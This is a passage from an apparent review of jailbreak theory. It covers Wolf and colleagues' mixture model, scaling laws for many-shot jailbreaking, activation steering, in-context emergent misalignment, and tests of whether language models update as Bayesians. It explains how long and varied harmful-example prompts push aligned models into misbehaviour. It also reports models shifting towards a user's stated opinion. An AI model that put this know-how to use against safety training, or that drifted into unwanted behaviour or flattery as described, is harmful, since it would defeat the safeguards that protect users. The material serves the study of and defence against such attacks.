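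In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues fed the chat model longer and longer texts from an ill-behaved stand-in and measured the KL divergence between the two models. If the mixture picture is right, the divergence starts near ln(1/α), falls by β with each sentence and levels off close to zero. A line fitted to the first three sentences gave a predicted length of (1/β) ln(1/α) = 3 sentences. They then sampled 32 replies after each sentence of ten such texts and classified them by hand. The share of well-behaved replies fell at about the predicted length. Placing an aligning prompt first delayed the shift by about one sentence. Theorem 2 allows for a longer delay, since with the measured parameters even a one-sentence aligning prompt adds 3.6 sentences to the sufficient length.

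The fitted ratio does not agree with the separately measured parameters. Dividing 18 to 30 nats by a β of 20 gives 0.9 to 1.5 sentences, half the fitted value or less. A ratio of 3 would require a β of only 6 to 10. The difference is probably because the two experiments used different stand-ins. Wolf and colleagues trained the stand-in for measuring β on statements separated by line breaks, and the one for the convergence experiment on statements separated by the markers of the model's chat format.

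The β measurement used line breaks because the chat model resisted misalignment in that format and could therefore stand in for W. The same model stayed well-behaved through a series of ill-behaved sentences with line breaks but gave way after about three in another format. If text with line breaks provided 20 nats of evidence per sentence for a component with a weight of e^−30 or more, the model should have given way within two sentences. The theory can accommodate this result by giving that component a much smaller weight, but it offers no way to know the weight before the test. The convergence experiment supports the claim that a model can move towards an ill-behaved distribution at roughly the predicted rate more strongly than the claim that the measured β predicts when it will.

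Wolf and colleagues also tested the pretrained Llama 2 13B, before any safety training. It gave negative replies after a single sentence, and its estimated β was only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. They suggest that safety training may lower the weight of unwanted behaviour but also make it easier to distinguish from other behaviour, which would partly undo the increase in the prompt length needed to misalign the model. They leave this as a conjecture, and their comparison mixes two text formats. Arora and colleagues found that training changed only the starting probability, which does not support the idea that training makes unwanted behaviour easier to distinguish.

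### Sufficient lengths and their assumptions

The theorems give lengths that suffice, but Wolf and colleagues note in an appendix that shorter prompts may also work. The proof relies on average text from U, not on the most persuasive text an attacker could choose. They mention limits on prompt length as a possible safeguard in theory, but capping prompts just below the length in Theorem 1 would not guarantee safety.

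The theorem also requires α, the behaviour's weight, to be above zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that common training methods do not reduce this weight to zero, because they only shift probability between outputs, so whatever the base model could produce remains possible. When they put increasingly thorough filters around several models, the measured rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. However, they detected harm by keywords, and false alarms from such a test would keep the measured rate above zero even for a perfectly safe system.

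α can be zero even if every harmful sentence is possible. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and writes an unwanted sentence 1% of the time, at random. Any unwanted sentence is possible, but no prompt makes one more likely. A source that always writes unwanted sentences could account for at most 0.01ⁿ of this model's n-sentence texts, which approaches zero as n grows. Theorem 1 assumes a source that behaves badly after every prompt and whose weight stays fixed at every length. That assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because once such a source has some weight and text can keep providing evidence for it, enough text will make it dominant. The theorem contributes the rate at which this happens.

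Real text can also change character partway through, as when a villain reforms or a forum thread gets a new contributor. Suppose that before each sentence there is a 10% chance of a switch from U to W and a 0.1% chance of a switch from W to U. Then no prompt, however long, can raise the probability that the next sentence comes from U above 90%, and no number of earlier refusals can push the deficit above 6.9 nats. Old evidence loses its value, so one strong message late in a conversation can matter more than the thirty before it.

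Wolf and colleagues show that misalignment remains possible even if later sentences carry less evidence, provided the evidence in the n-th sentence falls as β/n^η with η below 1. The total evidence then still grows without limit, but more slowly. With a β of 2, the total exceeds a deficit of 13.8 nats after about 7 sentences if the evidence per sentence is constant, and after about 18 if η is one half. If the evidence fell fast enough for the total to have a ceiling, a sufficiently small α would protect the model against text of any length.

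Finally, the score applies only to the next sentence, so a model that opens with an ill-behaved sentence and then recovers counts as misaligned. Evaluating longer outputs would require a score for whole replies, with new values of α and β.

### Later theory

Other proofs that aligned models remain vulnerable start from different assumptions and give no prompt length. *Mission Impossible* (2024) derives the probability that an attacker with limited power over the model's output finds a working prompt. This probability rises with the attacker's power and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, do not assume a mixture and trace the weakness to the network's structure.

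*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies defence against attacks that append a string of text to a request. For a linear transformer, a simplified model, it proves a limit on the error that depends on √M divided by the length of the strings used in training, where M is the length of the attacker's string. The training strings therefore need to grow only as √M to defend against longer attacks. In tests on real models, attack success rose with the same ratio. The proof describes a model whose parameters change in training, whereas Wolf and colleagues hold the model fixed and recommend methods that control a model's internal state while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues later modelled one such method, activation steering, as a constant added to the log-odds. Their predicted crossing points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

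Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) present the closest successor to the mixture theory in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, which studies models that accept images as well as text. They too assume a safe and a harmful mode and add up log-likelihood ratios, but they count example exchanges instead of sentences. To support the two modes, they report that two clusters describe the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B better than one, three or four. Such clusters may reflect different kinds of input, so they are weak evidence for a mixture in Wolf and colleagues' sense.

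Their data are more useful on counter-evidence. In their equation, each harmful example raises the log-odds and each benign one lowers them. With eight harmful examples in the prompt, text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 53.1% of the time. With two harmful and six benign examples, the rate was 25.8%, close to the 21.5% with no examples. Image attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time with the two-to-six mix and 26.3% with no examples, while mixed attacks succeeded less often with the two-to-six mix (29.4%) than with no examples (35.4%). The two kinds of example therefore roughly cancel at that ratio, which makes a benign example worth about a third of a harmful one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 show a similar pattern. If refusals in a real conversation had the same relative strength, they would slow an attacker down but not stop one who supplied a fully harmful example at every turn, though an ordinary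 user message is usually weaker evidence than such an example.

Zhang and colleagues also spread the same examples over several turns of dialogue. With eight harmful examples, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B was four to six percentage points lower than with all eight in a single prompt, for all three kinds of attack. They conclude that the total evidence matters, regardless of its placement. The small gap is in the direction Theorem 3 predicts, but the experiment does not show whether replies caused it.

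Their main evidence for the theory is that attacks succeed more often with more harmful examples, which many other theories would also predict. A stricter prediction is that each example adds the same amount of evidence, and the figures do not fit it well. On Qwen3-VL-8B, text attacks succeeded 21.5% of the time with no examples, 43.5% with four, 53.1% with eight and 61.7% with twelve. If we treat the success rate as the probability of the harmful mode, the first four examples add 1.0 nats of evidence, the next four 0.4 and the last four 0.35. Similarly, on GPT-5.4 the first four examples add 1.2 nats and the next four add 0.3.

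## How quickly does behaviour change as examples pile up in one prompt?

A many-shot prompt is the simplest setting for measuring how evidence accumulates, because every example demonstrates the same unwanted behaviour and the model writes no replies of its own that could count as evidence against that behaviour. Researchers have fitted three laws to the resulting curves. In all three, the behaviour becomes more likely with more examples, but they give different estimates of how much the hundredth example adds, and therefore of how many examples it takes to produce the behaviour.

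### A power law

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested prompts containing up to several hundred invented exchanges, or "shots", in which an assistant complied with requests that models normally refuse. It tested them on 2023 versions of Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On several kinds of harmful request, five shots never worked on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful responses was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about whether the model endorses statements typical of traits such as psychopathy, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers.

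Success rates reveal little while an attack almost always fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer, averaged over many requests. The loss fell with the number of shots n according to

loss(n) = C × n^(−α) + F.

The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls. (It is unrelated to Wolf and colleagues' α, the weight of the ill-behaved component.) F is the part of the loss that no number of examples can remove. If F is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −α and an intercept fixed by C. For example, with C = 8 and α = 0.5, the loss is 8 nats after one shot (a probability of 0.03%), 1 nat after 64 (37%) and 0.5 nats after 256 (61%).

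The law also describes harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack works by the same mechanism as ordinary learning from examples. If so, it may be hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging that ability. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples. Changing the layout of the examples moved the line up or down but barely changed its slope.

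The topics of the examples also mattered. For requests involving deception, examples only about discrimination failed, whereas examples from every topic except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. On the latent-hypothesis view, varied examples support the hypothesis that the assistant complies with anything, while examples from one topic fit a narrower hypothesis equally well.

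The power law gives no usable figure for a prompt with no examples, because the predicted loss becomes infinite as n approaches zero. C is the loss after one example. The formula also has no term for the model's prior, and its parameters do not separate that prior from what the model learned.

### A law derived from Bayes' rule

Arora and colleagues derived an alternative in which the parameters have those meanings. In the two-hypothesis version, U starts with probability ρ and W with 1 − ρ. An example of the unwanted behaviour has probability P under U and a smaller probability Q under W. The derivation assumes that all the examples are identical, and it has three steps.

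1. Each example multiplies the odds of U to W by P/Q, so after n examples the odds are ρPⁿ to (1 − ρ)Qⁿ.
2. The probability that the next example also shows the behaviour is the average of P and Q, weighted by those odds.
3. Real examples may carry more or less evidence than one full update, so a fitted coefficient K, the learning efficiency, multiplies n.

The result is

p(n) = [ρP^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ)Q^(Kn+1)] / [ρP^(Kn) + (1 − ρ)Q^(Kn)].

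The log-odds of U grow by K × ln(P/Q) per shot, as in the earlier examples with constant evidence per turn. The crossing point is therefore

n* = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) / (K ln(P/Q)).

Suppose ρ is 0.001, P is 0.9, Q is 0.01 and K is 0.05. Each shot then adds 0.22 nats of evidence for U, and U becomes the more probable hypothesis after about 31 shots. The probability of the behaviour starts at 1.1%, reaches about 46% at that point and levels off at 90%, because U produces the behaviour only 90% of the time. If training lowers ρ to one in a million, U takes about 61 shots to become the more probable hypothesis.

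The fitted efficiency, K, can be very low on real models. For harmful requests to the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, K was 0.035, so each example counted for about a thirtieth of a full update. If these models are Bayesian, they do not treat each example as an independent observation.

### Which curve fits better

Arora and colleagues first compared the laws on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic data set introduced earlier. Its five sources were equally common in training, so the fitted Bayesian priors should have been roughly equal, and they were. The efficiency K also rose with example length, as it should if longer examples are more informative.

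When the group fitted each law to a whole curve, the errors were almost the same. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.049, as a fraction of the mean probability, compared with 0.062 for the power law. The Bayesian law loses this advantage when the fit uses the first 10% of the curve. Averaged over the five model sizes, its error is then 0.044, compared with 0.042 for the power law, and the two remain close at 20% and 50%.

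The advantage also depends on simplifying the Bayesian law. The full law for five sources has 31 parameters, and its prediction error from the first 5% was 0.182, the worst of the laws tested. The version that did best has 16 parameters because it assumes that each source gives examples from all the other sources the same probability. The better forecasts may therefore come as much from having fewer parameters as from Bayes' rule.

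On seven instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. All the laws fitted some behaviours much better than others. The Bayesian law fitted yes-or-no personality questions best, with an error between 0.01 and 0.11. Its fit was worst on harmful requests, the data closest to a real attack, with an error between 0.19 and 1.21. The group measured only the probability of a compliant opening to those requests, and low probabilities inflate the error because it is relative to the mean.

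### What safety training changes

Safety training could make a model less likely to show unwanted behaviour at the start, or make it slower to pick up the behaviour from examples. Anil and colleagues tracked both effects during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely at the start, but the exponent, which measures how quickly the model picks up the behaviour, did not fall.

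They then trained the model to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, and tested it with up to 30. Again only the intercept moved, and the model still learned harmful behaviour from harmful examples at much the same rate. The supervised training did flatten the curve for harmless answers, because the model no longer needed harmless examples in the prompt to give them.

A higher intercept can still greatly increase the number of shots an attack needs. Under the power law with no floor, multiplying C by f multiplies the number of shots needed by f^(1/α). Doubling C therefore requires four times as many shots if α is 0.5, and sixteen times as many if α is 0.25. That might be enough to protect a model that accepts only short inputs. However, combining a many-shot prompt with a different type of attack lowered the loss at every prompt length tested, and a lower intercept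 reduces the number of shots needed according to the same formula.

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Llama 3.1 8B, partly because the probability of U eventually approached 1 both before and after instruction training. However, their fitted parameters do not fully match the claim that training lowered only the prior.

| Llama 3.1 8B | K before training | K after | P before | P after |
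|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

K fell by more than half and P rose on the personality questions, while K more than doubled and P fell on harmful requests. The evidence per shot depends on K, P and Q, so a change in K alone does not show whether the model learns more or less from each example. But the parameters other than the prior clearly changed. In the synthetic experiments, where the group controlled everything, supervised fine-tuning on one of the five sources shifted the prior abruptly once the amount of data passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models.

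Text placed around the examples can matter more than the number of examples. Anil and colleagues tested two defences separately against a 205-shot prompt that succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the rate to 54%, while putting written warnings before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. In log-odds, these are drops of 0.3 and 4.3 nats. The Bayesian law counts shots, so the warnings' effect would have to enter it as a change in the prior.

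### Evidence that slows down

The third law keeps the Bayesian sum but lets each example add less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues start from the personality questions, where every example in the prompt matches the target persona. An ideal observer's evidence would then grow in proportion to the number of shots N. Earlier measurements had found power laws instead, so they suppose that the n-th example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α). Adding up N such contributions gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), and the log-odds become

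log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α).

The prior log-odds are b, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The term a·m represents activation steering, a direct intervention that adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state: m is the strength of the intervention and a is the model's sensitivity to it. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossing point,

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Without an intervention, b = −8, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 give a crossing point of 8² = 64 shots. With b = −12, it is 12² = 144 shots. If each shot added a constant 1 nat, the crossing points would be 8 and 12 shots.

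| Prior log-odds b | Shots needed if evidence grows as N | Shots needed if evidence grows as √N |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | 16 |
| −8 | 8 | 64 |
| −12 | 12 | 144 |
| −16 | 16 | 256 |

When each added shot provides less evidence than the last, lowering the prior b increases the number of shots needed by more. Going from −8 to −12 makes the deficit 50% larger but the prompt 125% longer. Steering worth 4 nats towards the behaviour moves a model up one row of the table. At b = −12, this reduces the number of shots needed by 80, compared with four if every shot provided equal evidence.

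The crossing point is also very sensitive to α. With b = −8 and γ = 1, it is 20 shots for α = 0.3, 64 for 0.5, 181 for 0.6 and 1,024 for 0.7. An error of 0.1 in α can therefore matter more than a large error in the prior.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each: the three traits in the Llama 3.1 8B table above and two forms of moral nihilism. For each combination of model and persona, they tested every pairing of 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, with 29 steering strengths, and averaged over 100 randomly chosen sets of examples for each pairing. They then fitted the formula's four parameters to the 725 averages.

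On Llama 3.1 8B, predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. For crossing points, the correlation was 0.97 on both this model and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Overall predictions were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.87, for traits the models already tended to endorse, such as an interest in science. The larger Llama 3.1 70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, which agrees with the finding that larger Claude 2.0 models learned faster.

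The held-out data used new steering strengths but the same shot counts as the fit, so these high correlations show that the formula can predict how an intervention shifts the curve, but they don't test forecasts from short prompts to long ones. They also don't rule out a consistent error, since predictions that were always twice the true value would correlate perfectly. And the group chose personas that it expected a model to adopt almost completely within 128 shots, so a behaviour that training suppresses more strongly might follow a different curve.

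Another weakness of the derivation is that it assumes the loss falls as a power of the number of examples, but in the final formula the loss falls faster than any power once the model passes the crossing point. The slowing term is therefore better understood as an assumption that improves the fit than as a consequence of Bayes' rule. A true Bayesian could also gain less from each successive example if the examples resembled one another.

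The shrinking gains that Zhang, Mistry and colleagues measured on newer models provide a small independent check. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the evidence from text attacks grew roughly as N^0.49, close to the square root in the worked example. On GPT-5.4, the exponent was only about 0.3. There are only three data points for one model and two for the other, which is too few to establish a law.

### How fast the remaining doubt shrinks

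The three laws also differ on what happens after the crossing point to the probability that the model still assigns to W. Only the law with constant evidence per shot keeps the error exponent above zero as shots accumulate, which means that this probability keeps falling exponentially.

- If evidence grows in proportion to N, the doubt eventually falls as exp(−γN). The exponent per shot is the constant γ.
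- If it grows as N^(1−α), the doubt falls as exp(−γN^(1−α)), known as a stretched exponential. The exponent per shot is γN^(−α), which tends to zero.
- Under the power law with no floor, the probability of the behaviour is roughly exp(−C·n^(−α)), so for large n the doubt is about C·n^(−α). This is polynomial decay, and here too the exponent per shot tends to zero.

If the floor F is positive, the doubt in the last case never disappears. This comparison applies most directly to one-word answers. For longer replies, the loss also includes the model's uncertainty about wording, which can stay high even when the model is certain to comply.

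The table shows the remaining doubt for three hypothetical curves that all reach 50% at 64 shots. The first starts from a prior of −8 nats and adds 0.125 nats per shot. The second starts from the same prior and adds a total of √N nats after N shots. The third is a power law with α = 0.5 and no floor.

| Shots | Constant evidence | Evidence growing as √N | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 75% |
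| 64 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 128 | 0.03% | 3.5% | 39% |
| 256 | 4 in 100 billion | 0.03% | 29% |
| 1,024 | effectively zero | 4 in 100 billion | 16% |

A developer who knows only the crossing point knows little about the rest of the curve. At 16 shots, the probability of unwanted behaviour is 0.2% on the first curve and 25% on the third. At 256 shots, the first model almost never behaves well, while the third still does nearly a third of the time. Fixed-length error estimates from hypothesis testing assume that the error shrinks at a constant exponential rate with each observation. If later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, these estimates would greatly overstate how quickly the remaining uncertainty disappears.

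An average can follow a power law even when no individual request does. Suppose the doubt falls exponentially for each request, but at different rates, which are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.1 per shot. The average doubt after n shots is then 1/(1 + 0.1n), which approaches a power law as n grows. After 90 shots the average is 10%, although a request with the average rate has a doubt of only 0.01%, because most of the remaining doubt comes from requests where it falls slowly. Anil and colleagues averaged over requests, so their law may partly reflect how much requests differ. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages, and note that their model fits these better than it fits the raw data.

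All three laws also measure a prompt's length only by its number of examples. But Kim, Lee and colleagues found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that even random text can weaken refusals if there is enough of it.

### Narrow examples, broad misbehaviour and recent models

Many-shot measurements have not kept up with newer models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one example of a refusal to the end of a prompt. It lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of Llama 3 as its targets. Its prompts averaged between about 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, a small fraction of the length of the longest ones used in 2024.

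More recent evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues then showed that examples in a prompt can produce it without changing the model's parameters. In terms of latent hypotheses, examples of reckless financial advice support both "this assistant is reckless about money" and the broader "this assistant is reckless".

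Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving either risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then asked it 64 questions from a standard test of broad misalignment, and repeated the experiment with ten separate sets of examples for each topic. The model gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial examples and 32.3% after the sports examples. When they excluded every question related to money, physical risk, health, crime or vulnerable people, the rates were still 28.6% and 31.4%. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer confirmed the effect.

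Eight examples is far fewer than the 128 or 256 used in the earlier experiments. The group also varied the number of examples, and the results do not resemble any of the three laws.

| Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers after risky financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| Misaligned answers after false statements | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

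With financial advice, the effect was strongest after two examples and had fallen by about four-fifths at 64. A ceiling at 40% would be compatible with the Bayesian law, since P can be well below 1, but a decline would not be, because under all three laws more examples of the same kind can only raise the probability. Liu and colleagues report that refusals increased in the longer prompts. A possible explanation, which the two-hypothesis laws don't allow for, is a third hypothesis, such as "this is an attempt to manipulate the model", that needs more examples to become probable and leads to refusal. But this part of the study used a single set of examples, so the decline could also be due to the particular examples added to the longer prompts, or to the length itself.

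How the examples appeared in the prompt mattered even more than their number. When Gemini received the same advice as documents to consult, the rate of misaligned answers was below 1%. A Bayesian reader would also make this distinction, because bad advice from the assistant itself is stronger evidence about its character than bad advice in a document, which a well-behaved assistant may well come across.

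Another of the group's results is harder to explain this way. When the harmful answers appeared as the assistant's own earlier turns in a real conversation history, with no request to continue in the same manner, Gemini gave misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time. On the same 35 questions, examples written into a single prompt produced rates of 53% to 68%. Earlier turns should be at least as good evidence about the assistant as examples in a prompt. The placement of the examples may not account for the whole gap, because the single prompt ended with an open space for the assistant's next answer, while the conversation ended with a user's message. Still, the gap is much larger than the four to six percentage points that Zhang, Mistry and colleagues found when they spread harmful examples over several turns. A crossing point measured in shots therefore cannot simply be read as a number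 of turns.

The effect also varied greatly between models. After the financial examples, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time and Kimi K2.5 1.6% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but the group collected only 32 answers from each model per condition, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Among older open-weight models, even 64 or 128 examples usually had little or no effect, and most of these models refused or became incoherent.

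## Do language models weigh evidence as the theory assumes?

Several laws fit the many-shot curves about equally well, partly because nobody knows how far a given set of examples should move a model. The right answer is known for coin flips: a Bayesian who starts out considering every bias of the coin equally likely, then sees seven heads in ten flips, gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 67%, on the next flip. Researchers can put the same flips in a prompt and compare the model's probability with that figure.

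### The martingale test

A Bayesian expects their prediction after seeing new data to equal, on average, their present one. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In the example, another head would raise the 67% to 69% and a tail would lower it to 62%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two average 67%. In the mixture theory, this property is why a model's own replies leave the probability of U unchanged on average. A model that lacks it could drift from its own output alone.

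Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for this kind of drift. They gave models a sequence of 50 coin flips and had them continue it many times. If the property holds, the average share of heads should be the same at every point in the continuations. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models drifted. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3 deviated clearly even in short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. As examples accumulated, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also fell more slowly than a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

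These models are now old, and the test rules out less than the conclusion suggests. The predictions for the next flip and the hundredth must agree only if the reader assumes the order of the flips doesn't matter. A Bayesian who suspected that someone might swap the coin partway through would also fail the test. The order of what is said in a conversation usually matters too.

### Bayesian on average

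Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models break these rules and measure the effect as the number of extra bits a model needs, compared with a Bayesian, to encode the next symbol. They prove that when a model reads examples in a single order, the average number of extra bits equals the number for a prediction averaged over all orders, plus a penalty for using only one. After 256 binary digits, the total was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. In small transformers they trained from scratch, order had an effect when the network received any of four standard position signals, but not when it received no signal about position.

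By this measure the models are close to Bayesian, but the measure gives little weight to some errors that matter when counting turns. Suppose the correct probability of an unwanted reply is 1 in 1,000 and the model's is 1 in 10,000. The error is only 0.002 bits by this measure, because the event is so rare. In log-odds the error is 2.3 nats. If each turn shifts the log-odds by half a nat, that moves the crossing point by nearly five turns.

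Averages can also make sudden shifts look like a gradual accumulation of evidence. Suppose that in each conversation the probability of unwanted behaviour stays near zero until some turn, then jumps to nearly one, and that this turn varies between conversations. If the turns follow a logistic distribution centred on turn 14 with a scale of two turns, the average over conversations is exactly the curve of a Bayesian who starts at odds of about 1 to 1,100 and gains 0.5 nats a turn. At turn ten, both averages are 12%. For the Bayesian, every conversation is at 12%, whereas in the other case 12% of conversations have already shifted and the rest haven't. The belief-dynamics curves fitted well, but they were fitted to averages, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

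### Evidence that arrives turn by turn

*BayesBench* measures seven models' probabilities after each new piece of evidence in a conversation. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question, read the probability of each answer letter, and rotate the letters among the answers to cancel any preference for one letter. The models are Llama 3 at 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion.

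In the simplest task, the model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, with a neutral acknowledgement in place of its reply. Its predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. A turn count measured on a small model may therefore be too high for a large one.

The size of the error also depended on how the flips were divided among messages, most of all for the smallest models. Given the same 100 flips, Qwen2.5 3B had an average error of 26 percentage points with one flip per turn, 15 with ten per turn and 18 with all 100 in one message. *BayesBench* reports this effect only for very short items, not for turns that each carry a complete piece of information.

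The second task tests the latent-hypothesis theory's assumption that a model acts on the hypothesis it infers. The model sees 50 film ratings from one user, with the titles disguised, and has to work out which of four types of viewer the user is and how they would rate another film. Llama 70B was better than Llama 3B at identifying the type of viewer but worse at predicting the rating. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the Bayesian answer) to 100 (no overlap), the error about the type of viewer fell from 61 for Llama 3B to 45 for Llama 70B, while the error about the rating rose from 28 to 53. Some of the error is unavoidable because the Bayesian reference had fuller data on each type. If unwanted behaviour shows the same mismatch between inference and action, a model's behaviour may not change at the turn when U becomes the more probable hypothesis.

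The other two tasks use ordinary language. In one, the model judges whether the writer of a Reddit post about a quarrel was in the wrong. The researchers split each of 100 such posts into segments, usually about eight, and revealed one segment per turn in two ways.

- **Passive observation:** the model reads the segments as written, with neutral acknowledgements in between.
- **Active engagement:** a second copy of the model plays the author and retells each segment in a neutral, apologetic or defensive style, while the model under test replies as an adviser.

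Active engagement made models less likely to blame the author, especially early on. This bias shrank in the larger models as more damaging facts came out, but the smaller ones tended to keep it. The author's style did not significantly affect the final verdict, but apologetic authors got more reassurance, some of it unwarranted.

In the last task, judging how urgently a patient needs care, active engagement lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5 to 17 percentage points in five of the seven models. The two largest models showed no clear change.

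The comparison doesn't show that the model's own sympathetic replies caused the bias, because the active condition in the quarrel task also reworded the evidence and told the model to hold a conversation instead of giving a verdict. Only 14 of the 100 authors were in the wrong, so the results for that group come from few cases.

Longer exchanges may make models worse at updating on evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models roughly followed Bayes' rule in the early rounds of a strategic interaction but followed it less closely as the interaction went on.

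### A user's opinion as evidence

An opinion is evidence, so a model that shifts towards a user's view is not necessarily flattering the user. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate flattery from the use of opinions as evidence by giving a model the same facts in three versions. One contains no opinion, one says that a named third person expects a certain outcome, and in one the user states that expectation in the first person. The questions concern how a conversation will end, whether an act is moral and whether a culture would accept it.

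| Model | Shift in log-odds from a third person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |

The further shift was statistically significant for all six models. If the logarithms are natural, it multiplies the odds by 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 3.2 for Llama 3.2 1B. A deficit of 6.91 nats equals about 100 shifts the size of Haiku's or six the size of Llama's. This comparison gives a sense of scale but isn't a forecast, because Atwell and colleagues measured a single statement, and a user who repeats an opinion adds little new evidence. Some of the shift may also be rational, since a user may know more about their own situation than a stranger does.

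Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence under each outcome, then calculated from those figures what its answer should have been. When the model's answer was already too high, the user's opinion usually increased the error, and when it was too low, the opinion usually reduced it. Much of this pattern is to be expected, since anything that raises the answer would have the same effects. Still, a model can look more Bayesian because two errors cancel out.

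Training can reduce the user's influence but may increase a third person's. After Llama 3.2 1B was fine-tuned on its own most consistent answers, the difference between its shift for a user and its shift for a third person fell from 1.16 to 0.12. However, its shift for the third person rose from −0.04 to 0.66.

### Does scale or reasoning help?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models without any post-training, larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. Atwell and colleagues tested post-trained models and saw little effect of size.

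Letting a model reason before it answers makes a much bigger difference, at least on calculation tasks. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify an animal through yes-or-no questions and classify invented proteins from experimental results. Without reasoning, all five open-weight models ended up assigning the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian investigator would. With reasoning, the three models that support it were almost exactly right on the simpler protein problems. On the animal task, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own stated probabilities for up to ten questions.

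The protein prompts, however, include every probability and an instruction to calculate the result. In the dialogues the theory describes, a model isn't given the prior odds that it is playing a misbehaving character, and its behaviour shifts without anyone requesting a calculation. The ability to apply Bayes' rule on request is therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour follows the rule.

They also found a bigger problem for turn estimates. When models gave related forecasts in separate conversations, the forecasts contradicted one another in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule of probability tested. Within a single conversation, Gemma 4 31B's forecasts contradicted one another in only one of 30 cases. An estimate of turns typically takes the prior from one set of prompts and the evidence per turn from another, so the two figures may not belong to one consistent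 set of beliefs.

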